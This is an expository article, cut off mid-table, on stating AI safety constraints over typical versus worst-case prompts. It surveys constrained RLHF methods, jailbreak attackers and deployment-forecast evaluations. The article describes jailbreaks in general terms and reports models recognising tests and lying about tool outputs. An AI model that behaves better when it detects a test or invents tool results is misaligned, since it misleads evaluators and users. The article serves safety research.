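# Stating AI safety constraints over worst-case rather than typical prompts

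## What does it mean to state a safety constraint over a distribution of prompts?

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces another, the answer. A safety constraint requires that certain answers, such as working instructions for a nerve agent or a stranger's home address, appear very rarely or never. A typical example is "fewer than one harmful answer in 100,000 conversations". This figure means little unless the constraint also specifies which conversations are counted. A model that mostly gets questions about cooking will meet almost any limit, but the same model may do badly when its users want to know how to make poison.

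A model's measured failure rate depends on the prompts used to test it. A prompt distribution gives the probability that each prompt reaches the model, and the deployment distribution is the one a released model receives in ordinary use. Safety constraints differ in how much they depend on such a distribution. Some apply on average over a single distribution, others on average over a set of distributions, and the strictest apply to every possible prompt.

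### Prompts, answers and costs

Let $x$ stand for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. Models usually pick their answers partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. We write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model responds to $x$ with $y$, and $P$ for the distribution of prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) separates fine-tuning data similarly, with one distribution for prompts, another for answers and a third for human preferences between answers. For safety, the separation between prompts and answers matters most, because the developer shapes $\pi$ while users largely determine $P$.

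A cost function $c(x,y)$ scores how harmful an answer is to a given prompt. A score above zero counts as unsafe, and zero or below as safe, a convention that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used in *Safe RLHF*. The cost function is itself a trained model and makes mistakes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a harmless answer to a prompt that begins "My book includes a jailbreak scene". A cost model of the *Safe RLHF* type scored the answer 0.80, on the unsafe side, while the paper's own cost model scored it 0.05. The paper traces the error to training on comparisons, where a harmless answer can get a high cost just because the training data paired it with an even safer one. All the constraints below are subject to such errors.

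For a single fixed prompt, the useful quantity is the chance that one sampled answer is unsafe:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[\,c(x,y)>0\,]$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability, which is easy to underestimate. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave several open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trickery in the wording. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word fragment, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For most of these prompts, then, $p(x)$ was small but above zero.

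### Constraints from weakest to strictest

The order that follows is approximate, because each form has a threshold, and a weak form with a strict threshold can demand more than a strong form with a loose one. The idea of a scale is older than current chatbots. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues placed average-case and worst-case training of image classifiers at two ends of a spectrum and argued for a point in between, where a classifier withstands most disturbances of its input rather than all of them.

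The weakest form, the **expected constraint**, limits the average cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[\,c(x,y)\,]\le d$$

A constraint on expected cost over a distribution of prompts permits any number of unsafe answers, provided that safe ones offset them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show this with two prompts. The answer to the first has a cost of −10 and the answer to the second a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this effect "safety compensation". *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still uses an expected-cost constraint to choose among candidate answers from a model whose weights stay fixed.

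A **limit on the probability of an unsafe answer**, which the optimization literature calls a chance constraint, counts failures instead of averaging scores:

$$\Pr_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[\,c(x,y)>0\,]\le\alpha$$

A chance constraint permits a share $\alpha$ of answers to be unsafe, with no limit on how harmful those answers are. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a version of it to fine-tuning. They measure how much worse a model becomes on each safety example after fine-tuning, and require that at most a share $\alpha$ of the examples worsen by more than a threshold $\tau$. They argue against constraining the average because if a share $\alpha$ of the examples worsen by slightly more than $\tau$ and the rest not at all, the average is only slightly more than $\alpha\tau$. With $\tau=10$ and a limit of 1 on the average, 9% of the examples can worsen by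 11 and the average is still 0.99. If costs cannot go below zero, limiting the average gives some protection, since by Markov's inequality no more than 10% of the examples could exceed 10 here. This bound does not hold if costs can be negative, as in the example from Peng and colleagues.

If the cost takes only the values 0 and 1, the average cost is the probability of an unsafe answer and the two constraints are the same. "One in 100,000" is a limit of this kind, but a busy service can meet a limit on the rate and still give unsafe answers regularly. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one such output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

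Neither form controls how bad the worst cases are. **Conditional value at risk** (CVaR), a measure that *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) recommends for this reason, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. A CVaR limit reads:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(c(x,y)-\eta)_+\big]\right\}\le d$$

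Here $\eta$ is the cut-off at which the worst fraction begins, and the plus sign means that only the part of each cost above $\eta$ counts. Suppose two models each give an unsafe answer once in 200 times, with a cost of 1 for the first model and 100 for the second, and safe answers have a cost of zero. Both models pass a 1% limit on the probability of an unsafe answer. Half of the worst 1% of cases are unsafe for each model, so their CVaR values are 0.5 and 50. At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary average. When the limit $d$ is zero, a model that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the expected constraint and the probability limit at the same $\alpha$. The CVaR constraint permits an individual disaster as long as the average over the worst fraction stays within the limit.

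It also matters whether the worst fraction is taken within each prompt's answers or across prompts. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the worst answers to each prompt and then average the result over prompts. This guards against a rare bad answer to a common prompt, but averaging over prompts can still hide a rare prompt with very bad answers.

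Up to this point $P$ has been known and fixed. A **robust constraint** drops that assumption and requires the limit to hold for every distribution $Q$ in a stated collection $\mathcal{U}$, the ambiguity set:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[\,c(x,y)\,]\le d,\qquad \mathcal{U}=\{Q : D(Q,P)\le\rho\}$$

$D$ is a measure of distance between distributions and $\rho$ is the radius of the set. The constraint does not limit the model's behavior under distributions outside the set. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) means choosing the model that does best under the worst distribution in such a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe DRO as a blend of two older methods. Stochastic programming optimizes an average under one distribution that the planner claims to know. Robust optimization discards probabilities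 and prepares for the worst single outcome, which often makes it too cautious to be practical. They credit the blend to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many newspapers a vendor should stock when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand.

CVaR belongs to this family. A CVaR constraint on the average cost of each prompt is equivalent to a robust constraint whose ambiguity set contains every distribution that makes no prompt more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as $P$ does. A probability limit can also be made robust. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) requires each of several constraints to hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ under every distribution in the set, and notes that the worst distribution may differ between constraints. One would expect this for a language model, because the mix of prompts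 that draws out the most dangerous chemistry need not be the mix that draws out the most private addresses.

Much then depends on the radius. The guarantee in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026), which deals with control systems, holds only if the true distribution lies within a known distance of the nominal one. But Kim and colleagues note that if the set is very wide, the imagined adversary can put weight on prompts that hardly anyone would send, and training then focuses on those prompts.

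A **per-prompt constraint on a dataset** $\mathcal{D}$ removes averaging between prompts:

$$p(x)\le\delta\quad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal{D}$$

Under a per-prompt constraint, good behaviour on one prompt can no longer offset bad behaviour on another, but the constraint permits anything on prompts outside the dataset. Peng and colleagues define the strictest version, "critically safe", in which every answer to every prompt in the data has a cost of zero or less, so that $\delta=0$. Hardly any model can literally satisfy this, so a realistic per-prompt constraint needs a $\delta$ above zero. A language model writes one word fragment at a time, and the standard last step of the calculation gives every fragment in the vocabulary some positive probability. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely fragments or filters the output, any harmful text within the length limit is a possible answer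 to any prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore treat the probability of harm after safety training as very small but "rarely exactly zero", and try to bound it.

Checking individual prompts does not by itself show whether a constraint holds over a distribution of them. *BEAVER* (2025), a verification method, computes bounds that hold with certainty for a single prompt. To certify a whole distribution, it has to sample prompts (300 per task in one experiment), and the result holds only at a stated confidence, such as 95%.

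The last form applies to **every possible prompt**:

$$p(x)\le\delta\quad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal{X}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ contains all the texts the model can accept. It permits only the leftover probability $\delta$ on each sampled answer. $P$ has vanished from the formula. The same constraint results from a robust limit on the probability of an unsafe answer when the ambiguity set contains all distributions, because the worst of them piles its whole weight on the worst prompt. Nobody can check such a constraint by enumeration: a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 fragments each. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a method for steering models away from unsafe answers, disclaims any guarantee of this kind, since it would take a perfect classifier of safety for all prompts and answers.

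### Chance and choice

Whether a constraint over $P$ is enough depends on who sends the prompts. Ordinary users hit a weakness in the model by chance, so a tester with a good sample of their prompts can estimate how often this happens. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker, who searches for a weakness and keeps using it once found.

Computer security has long used this distinction. In 1995 Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, described designing protocols for hostile networks as programming a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted this with the more common task of programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. Schneier (2001), in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, used the same two images to contrast random faults with a malicious opponent who makes things fail "again and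 again".

Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The bank did not link the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-writing machine found that he could put another person's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and withdraw the other person's money. He taught others to do the same, and the bank eventually moved to fully online processing. No sample of ordinary withdrawals, however large, would have revealed the flaw, because honest customers do not rewrite their cards.

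Suppose a prompt draws an unsafe answer half the time, and ordinary users send it once in a trillion prompts. It adds $5\times10^{-13}$ to the failure rate under $P$, the distribution of ordinary prompts, which is too little for any test to detect. An attacker who discovers the prompt can send it repeatedly, and about half of the answers will be unsafe. The model is the same in both cases, and only the prompt distribution has changed. Repetition helps the attacker even against a per-prompt limit. If every prompt has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing an unsafe answer, someone who sends a prompt at that limit 10,000 times still has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

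Hostile prompts can still come from a fixed distribution. Jones and colleagues generated large numbers of queries designed to extract instructions for dangerous substances, but their simulated adversaries did not adapt to the model's answers. A tester can therefore sample these queries as from any other distribution. The difficulty begins when an adversary chooses the next prompt based on how the model answered the last one.

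Such a search usually produces a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. The attacker might wrap the request in a piece of fiction or translate it into a code. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes jailbreaks as tricking models into complying with "arbitrary harmful requests". The word "arbitrary" suggests the more worrying kind, a universal jailbreak, which can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An ordinary jailbreak may yield a single answer, but an attacker who has found a universal one can ask new questions with little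 extra effort. Others can too, because people share and refine methods in forums and chat groups.

### One million prompts a day

Suppose a model receives one million prompts a day, and its developer has promised to keep unsafe answers below 1 in 10,000. Ordinary users send 999,900 of those prompts, and good tests show that the model answers such prompts unsafely 1 time in 100,000. The other 100 come from attackers who have found a jailbreak that works half the time.

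In symbols, if $P$ is the distribution of ordinary prompts and $A$ that of the attackers' prompts, the model meets the mixture

$$Q=(1-\varepsilon)\,P+\varepsilon A,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Statisticians know this form from Peter Huber's work in the 1960s on contaminated data. As Kuhn and colleagues recount, most observations in that setting come from the true distribution and a few come from an arbitrary one. The developer tested on $P$, knows roughly how large $\varepsilon$ is, and has never seen $A$. The attackers' share equals the developer's limit only by coincidence.

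Whether the developer has kept the limit of 1 in 10,000 depends on which prompts the limit covers. An auditor would divide the day's unsafe answers by all the day's prompts, a user with an everyday question would look only at everyday prompts, and an official worried about the 100 attackers would look only at the attackers' prompts.

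## How are safety constraints over typical prompts written, and what do they promise?

Many methods for training a language model under a safety constraint build on *Safe RLHF*, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model until its answers score well. A single score must cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, raters must choose between a complete, well-organised answer, which is more helpful, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks, which is safer.

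### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model $r(x,y)$ on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model $c(x,y)$ on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels set the zero of the cost scale at the border between safe and unsafe answers.

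As they first wrote it, the goal was strict:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,y)\le 0\;\text{ for all }x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $P$ for the distribution of training prompts. The condition covers every answer the model can give, but only to prompts from $P$, so even this version promised nothing about other prompts. Dai and colleagues then replaced it with a condition on the average:

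$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[\,c(x,y)\,]+m\le 0$$

Their reason was that guaranteeing safety for all potential answers to a prompt is "not straightforward using RL methods". Reinforcement learning samples some answers and estimates an average from them. It can estimate an average cost in the same way as an average reward, but a condition on every answer also covers answers that the algorithm never samples.

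The developer sets the margin $m$ to control how often harmful answers occur, but the control is loose. Suppose no answer can have a cost below −20 and the average cost is −10. Almost half of the answers can still be unsafe, with costs just above zero, if the rest have costs of −20. In general, if costs cannot go below $-B$, an average of $-m$ ensures only that the share of unsafe answers is at most $1-m/B$.

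To train under this constraint, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda\ge 0$ that acts as a price on harm:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,y)\,]+m\big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first adjusts the model to raise $r-\lambda c$, with the weight $\lambda$ held fixed. It then raises $\lambda$ if the average cost $c$ is above $-m$ and lowers it if the average is below. At $\lambda=2$, lowering the cost by one point is worth as much as raising the reward $r$ by two.

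This arrangement tends to leave the average close to its limit, since any slack can be used to gain reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows this for a method that picks the best of several sampled answers by the score $r-\lambda c$. The average cost exceeded the limit when $\lambda$ was below a certain value, and the answers lost more helpfulness than the constraint required when $\lambda$ was above it. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) starts from a similar limit on expected cost, but adds up the cost step by step as the model writes.

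Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the constraint on expected cost but dropped reinforcement learning. They relabelled the preference data according to $r-\lambda c$ for a given $\lambda$, then trained the model directly on the new preferences. They sampled five answers to each of 2,000 test prompts, with a limit of zero on the average cost. A model trained at $\lambda=1$ had an average cost of −9.47 and an average reward of 2.90. They preferred the model trained at $\lambda=0.4$, which had a higher average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58, just within the limit. But its costs had a spread of ±16.70. If that is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly bell-shaped, about 49% of its answers were unsafe.

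The average also depends on the prompts the developer trains on. Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds, each with a different mix of prompts unrelated to safety and safety-related prompts from public datasets. After the first round, the model handled most of the safety-related prompts, so the researchers attacked it and added the prompts that worked. The resulting mix differs from both the prompts the model would receive in deployment and those an attacker would find by continuing to search. If the developer adds more easy prompts to the mix, the average cost falls even though the model answers each prompt as before.

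### Safety compensation and its repair

Safety compensation, which Peng and colleagues illustrated with two answers with costs of −10 and 5, has two effects during training. First, because the average cost is below the limit of zero, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the penalty on the unsafe answer disappears. Second, while $\lambda$ is still above zero, the penalty treats all reductions in cost alike, so lowering the first answer's cost from −10 to −20 counts as much as lowering the second's from 5 to −5. The resulting model can be needlessly restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others. Peng and colleagues tested a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under the expected constraint did not make it safer.

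Their repair, rectified policy optimization (RePO), returns to the strict condition and finds a way to write it as an average. Let $c_+=\max(c,0)$ be the positive part of the cost. It is never negative, and a quantity that is never negative averages to zero only if it is zero with probability one. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[\,c_+(x,y)\,]=0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(x,y)\le 0\;\text{ with probability }1$$

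In the example, the positive parts are 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5. The safe answer can no longer offset the unsafe one. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\,c_+(x,y)\,]\Big]$$

together with the usual term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

The formula resembles the one in *Safe RLHF*, but $\lambda$ behaves differently. The standard theory of Lagrange multipliers requires that at least one model bring the average violation below zero, which is impossible here because violations are never negative. Peng and colleagues therefore treat $\lambda$ as a penalty that never shrinks. After each batch of answers, it grows in proportion to the average violation, up to a cap. Training optimizes only helpfulness on the safe answers in a batch, and weighs helpfulness against cost on the unsafe ones. The cap keeps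 training stable, but it also lets a large enough reward outweigh a violation. The formula is equivalent to the strict condition only if $\lambda$ can grow without limit.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with *Safe RLHF* and with SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps. They used two small open models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B.

| Model | Training method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
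|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | *Safe RLHF* | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | *Safe RLHF* | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

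The *Safe RLHF* rows show safety compensation in practice. On Llama3.2-3B the average cost was −6.92, below zero, yet 23% of the answers were unsafe. RePO reduced the unsafe share to 9% on that model and from 9% to 4% on Alpaca-7B. The cost-model figures probably make every method trained against this cost model, including RePO, look safer than it is, because the same model also graded the test answers. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, mostly on a different set of prompts, rated 28% of RePO's answers unsafe on Alpaca-7B and 31% on Llama3.2-3B, but still ranked RePO first on both.

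RePO's repair still covers only the prompts in the dataset. The equivalence above concerns exact averages over prompts and answers, so zero violation in a finite sample does not show that the true violation is zero.

### Guarantees about the average

An expected constraint can hold on a sample and fail on the distribution behind it, simply because the sample was lucky. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this problem through a method called HC-RLHF. It divides the data in two. On the first part, the algorithm trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. On the second part, which training has not touched, the model takes a safety test. If $n$ test answers have an average cost $\bar c$ and a standard deviation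 $s$, the model passes a limit of $d$ when

$$\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\le d$$

where $t$ is the usual multiplier from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the algorithm returns the message "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

A theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, HC-RLHF will not return a model whose true average cost is above the limit. The theorem assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples. The guarantee covers the randomness in which prompts and answers were in the test sample. At $\delta=0.1$, the 90% confidence applies to the average cost and does not mean that 90% of answers are safe.

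The guarantee is about the average, so safety compensation remains possible. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 12 and the test uses 4,000 answers, as in one of the paper's experiments. The multiplier is then about 1.28, and the sample average has to be only 0.24 below the limit. This gap shrinks further with more data, making HC-RLHF's requirement almost identical to the expected constraint.

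In 30 trials at $\delta=0.1$, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. In one further run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met every limit, while *Safe RLHF* missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

Chittepu and colleagues include no jailbreak test in their main experiments. They acknowledge that their guarantee assumes prompts come from the same distribution in training and deployment, and that adversarial adaptation can weaken it. Harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

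*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, whose cost model the previous section described, also changes the constraint. Its method, CS-RLHF, replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,y)\,]-d,\;0\big)$$

CS-RLHF looks like RePO, but it averages the costs before taking the positive part, while RePO takes the positive part of each cost and then averages. With costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, RePO's penalty is $2.5\lambda$ and that of CS-RLHF is zero. The CS-RLHF paper uses the average deliberately. It argues that enforcing the limit for each sample would require a worst-case condition over the whole space of answers and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". This is a fair objection to a hard maximum, but it is weaker against RePO, which averages the violations and never has to find the largest one.

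CS-RLHF has another way to limit how much safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Its cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so even a very safe answer cannot contribute a negative score.

The theorem for CS-RLHF states that the average cost of an optimal solution exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. An optimal solution must do at least as well as the best model that respects the limit, so its penalty cannot exceed the reward it gains over that model. When rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, that gain is at most $R_{\max}$. (If rewards can fall to $-R_{\max}$, $\lambda$ must be twice as large.) The result covers the average over prompts and answers from one distribution. It assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it does not account for finite data. The experiments used a moderate $\lambda$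 chosen by trial, not from $R_{\max}$, so the theorem does not bound how far the trained model might exceed the limit.

On 120 jailbreak prompts that it had not seen in training, the CS-RLHF model gave 106 safe answers and the *Safe RLHF* model gave 22. These answers were rated by CS-RLHF's own cost model, which the researchers had trained on curated jailbreak examples. The gap was smaller when people compared the two models on 1,172 prompts that included some jailbreaks. They judged the CS-RLHF answer less harmful 677 times and the *Safe RLHF* answer less harmful 455 times, with 40 ties. The researchers fixed the prompts in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the model's defences. The researchers concede that their models may not stay safe as jailbreak prompts evolve.

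### Constraining the whole range of costs

Instead of limiting one number, a constraint can compare all of a model's costs with those of another model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do this with stochastic dominance, in a method called RAD. The new model's costs are stochastically smaller than those of a reference model if, for every level $t$,

$$\Pr(c_{\text{new}}>t)\le\Pr(c_{\text{ref}}>t)$$

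If we sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, the new model's cost must be no higher than the other model's at every position. This condition would rule out a model that improves its average while its worst answers get worse.

RAD does not enforce this condition directly. Let $F^{-1}(q)$ be the cost at position $q$ in the sorted list, with $q$ running from 0 to 1. The training constraint is

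$$\int_0^1\big(F^{-1}_{\text{ref}}(q)-F^{-1}_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

This measure adds up the improvement at the positions where the new model is better and ignores those where it is worse. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a harm score of 5, while 99% of the new model's answers score −20 and the other 1% score 100. The total improvement is $0.99\times 25=24.75$, well above the $\kappa=10$ used in the paper's experiments, even though the worst 1% of answers are far more harmful than before.

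Chittepu and colleagues state that a developer can aim the constraint at a chosen measure of risk, such as CVaR, by giving more weight to the high-cost positions. That risk then falls by at least $\kappa$, provided there are no positions at which the new model is worse. They report that such positions typically almost disappear by the end of training, but the constraint does not ensure this.

Even complete dominance over the reference model would not guarantee safe answers, because the reference model gave safe answers only 55% of the time in these experiments. Dominance also pools the costs of all prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the reference model answers the first safely and the second unsafely. A new model that does the reverse has the same distribution of costs, so it counts as no worse, even though users who mostly send the first prompt would get more unsafe answers.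 The comparison therefore covers the randomness of prompts and answers together, under one prompt distribution. RAD also provides no confidence bound for finite data.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model. On ordinary test prompts, *Safe RLHF* gave safe answers 93% of the time. RAD reached 97% when it weighted the worst 10% of costs, as CVaR does, but only 92% when it weighted all positions equally. The CVaR version gave fewer unsafe answers than *Safe RLHF* but had a higher average cost, so a lower average cost did not mean fewer unsafe answers.

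The researchers also tested all the models on HarmBench, a public collection of adversarially written harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful. Against *Safe RLHF*, the RAD version with exponentially increasing weights won 28% of comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest. The equally weighted version won 38% and lost 40%. The figures varied by several points between training runs, so the advantage is modest at best. Pairwise comparisons also do not show how often harmful requests succeeded.

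In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply a risk measure at each step as the model writes, so that an unlikely but very harmful continuation counts for more than it would in an average. The prompts still come from the training dataset.

### A single prompt distribution

Each of these methods defines its safety constraint over a single distribution of prompts, the one that supplied the training or test data, and none adds an ambiguity set to the constraint. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) use distributionally robust optimization to protect against shifts in the preference data a model learns from, but they set no separate limit on harm.

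*Safe Inference-Time Alignment* warns that the prompts used to set $\lambda$ may differ from those in deployment. It suggests drawing many random resamples of the calibration prompts, computing $\lambda$ for each, and using one of the higher values. The paper gives no theoretical analysis of this step. Because resampling only reuses prompts already in the set, it can allow for an unlucky sample but cannot add a jailbreak that the set lacks.

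The CVaR version of RAD comes closest to a robust constraint, although it is not presented as one. Because CVaR is linked to robust constraints, the guarantee, where it holds, also covers shifts that make no prompt more than ten times as common. For example, a jailbreak that accounts for one prompt in a million could become one in 100,000. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who sends that jailbreak every time, which makes it a million times as common.

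## How accurately can failure rates be forecast while the prompts stay typical?

Most people who use a language model are not attacking it. A safety claim about typical prompts describes the answers these people receive, and a developer can check it by forecasting the failure rate before release and counting the failures afterwards. Deliberately difficult prompts do not measure this rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in a set that had caused trouble for earlier models, but 0.06% of its answers in ordinary ChatGPT use contained harassment.

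Testing with difficult prompts can also miss a problem. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, yet in ordinary use about 11 of every 100,000 answers helped with such crimes. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will also look safer than it is, and models often recognise artificial tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the cases in every conventional test set and 5.4% of real conversations.

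### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, takes its prompts from real use. It has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the released product.
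3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Another language model, the grader, checks each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show a given kind is the forecast for it.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

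If $P_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of conversations with the old model, the forecast for behaviour $k$ is an estimate of

$$\Pr_{x\sim P_{\text{old}},\;y\sim\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|x)}[\,y\text{ shows behaviour }k\,]$$

The prompt $x$ is the whole conversation up to and including the user's latest message. The formula for the true rate has $P_{\text{new}}$ in place of $P_{\text{old}}$, so the forecast assumes that people will write to the new model much as they wrote to the old one. The forecast also covers only one reply, not the user's response to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

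Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from software that calls the models directly. It would therefore include some attempted jailbreaks, at whatever rate people make them in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but not attacks made through the excluded channels.

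### How close the forecasts came

The most important question for a release decision is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing sets of difficult prompts, which cover nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where those prompts drew no unsafe answers from any model and so could not show a change. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

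The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 behaviours in each of three releases), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Some behaviours are always far more common than others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will correlate well with the outcome. The size of the error is therefore more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

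Forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality, as these six behaviours show. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
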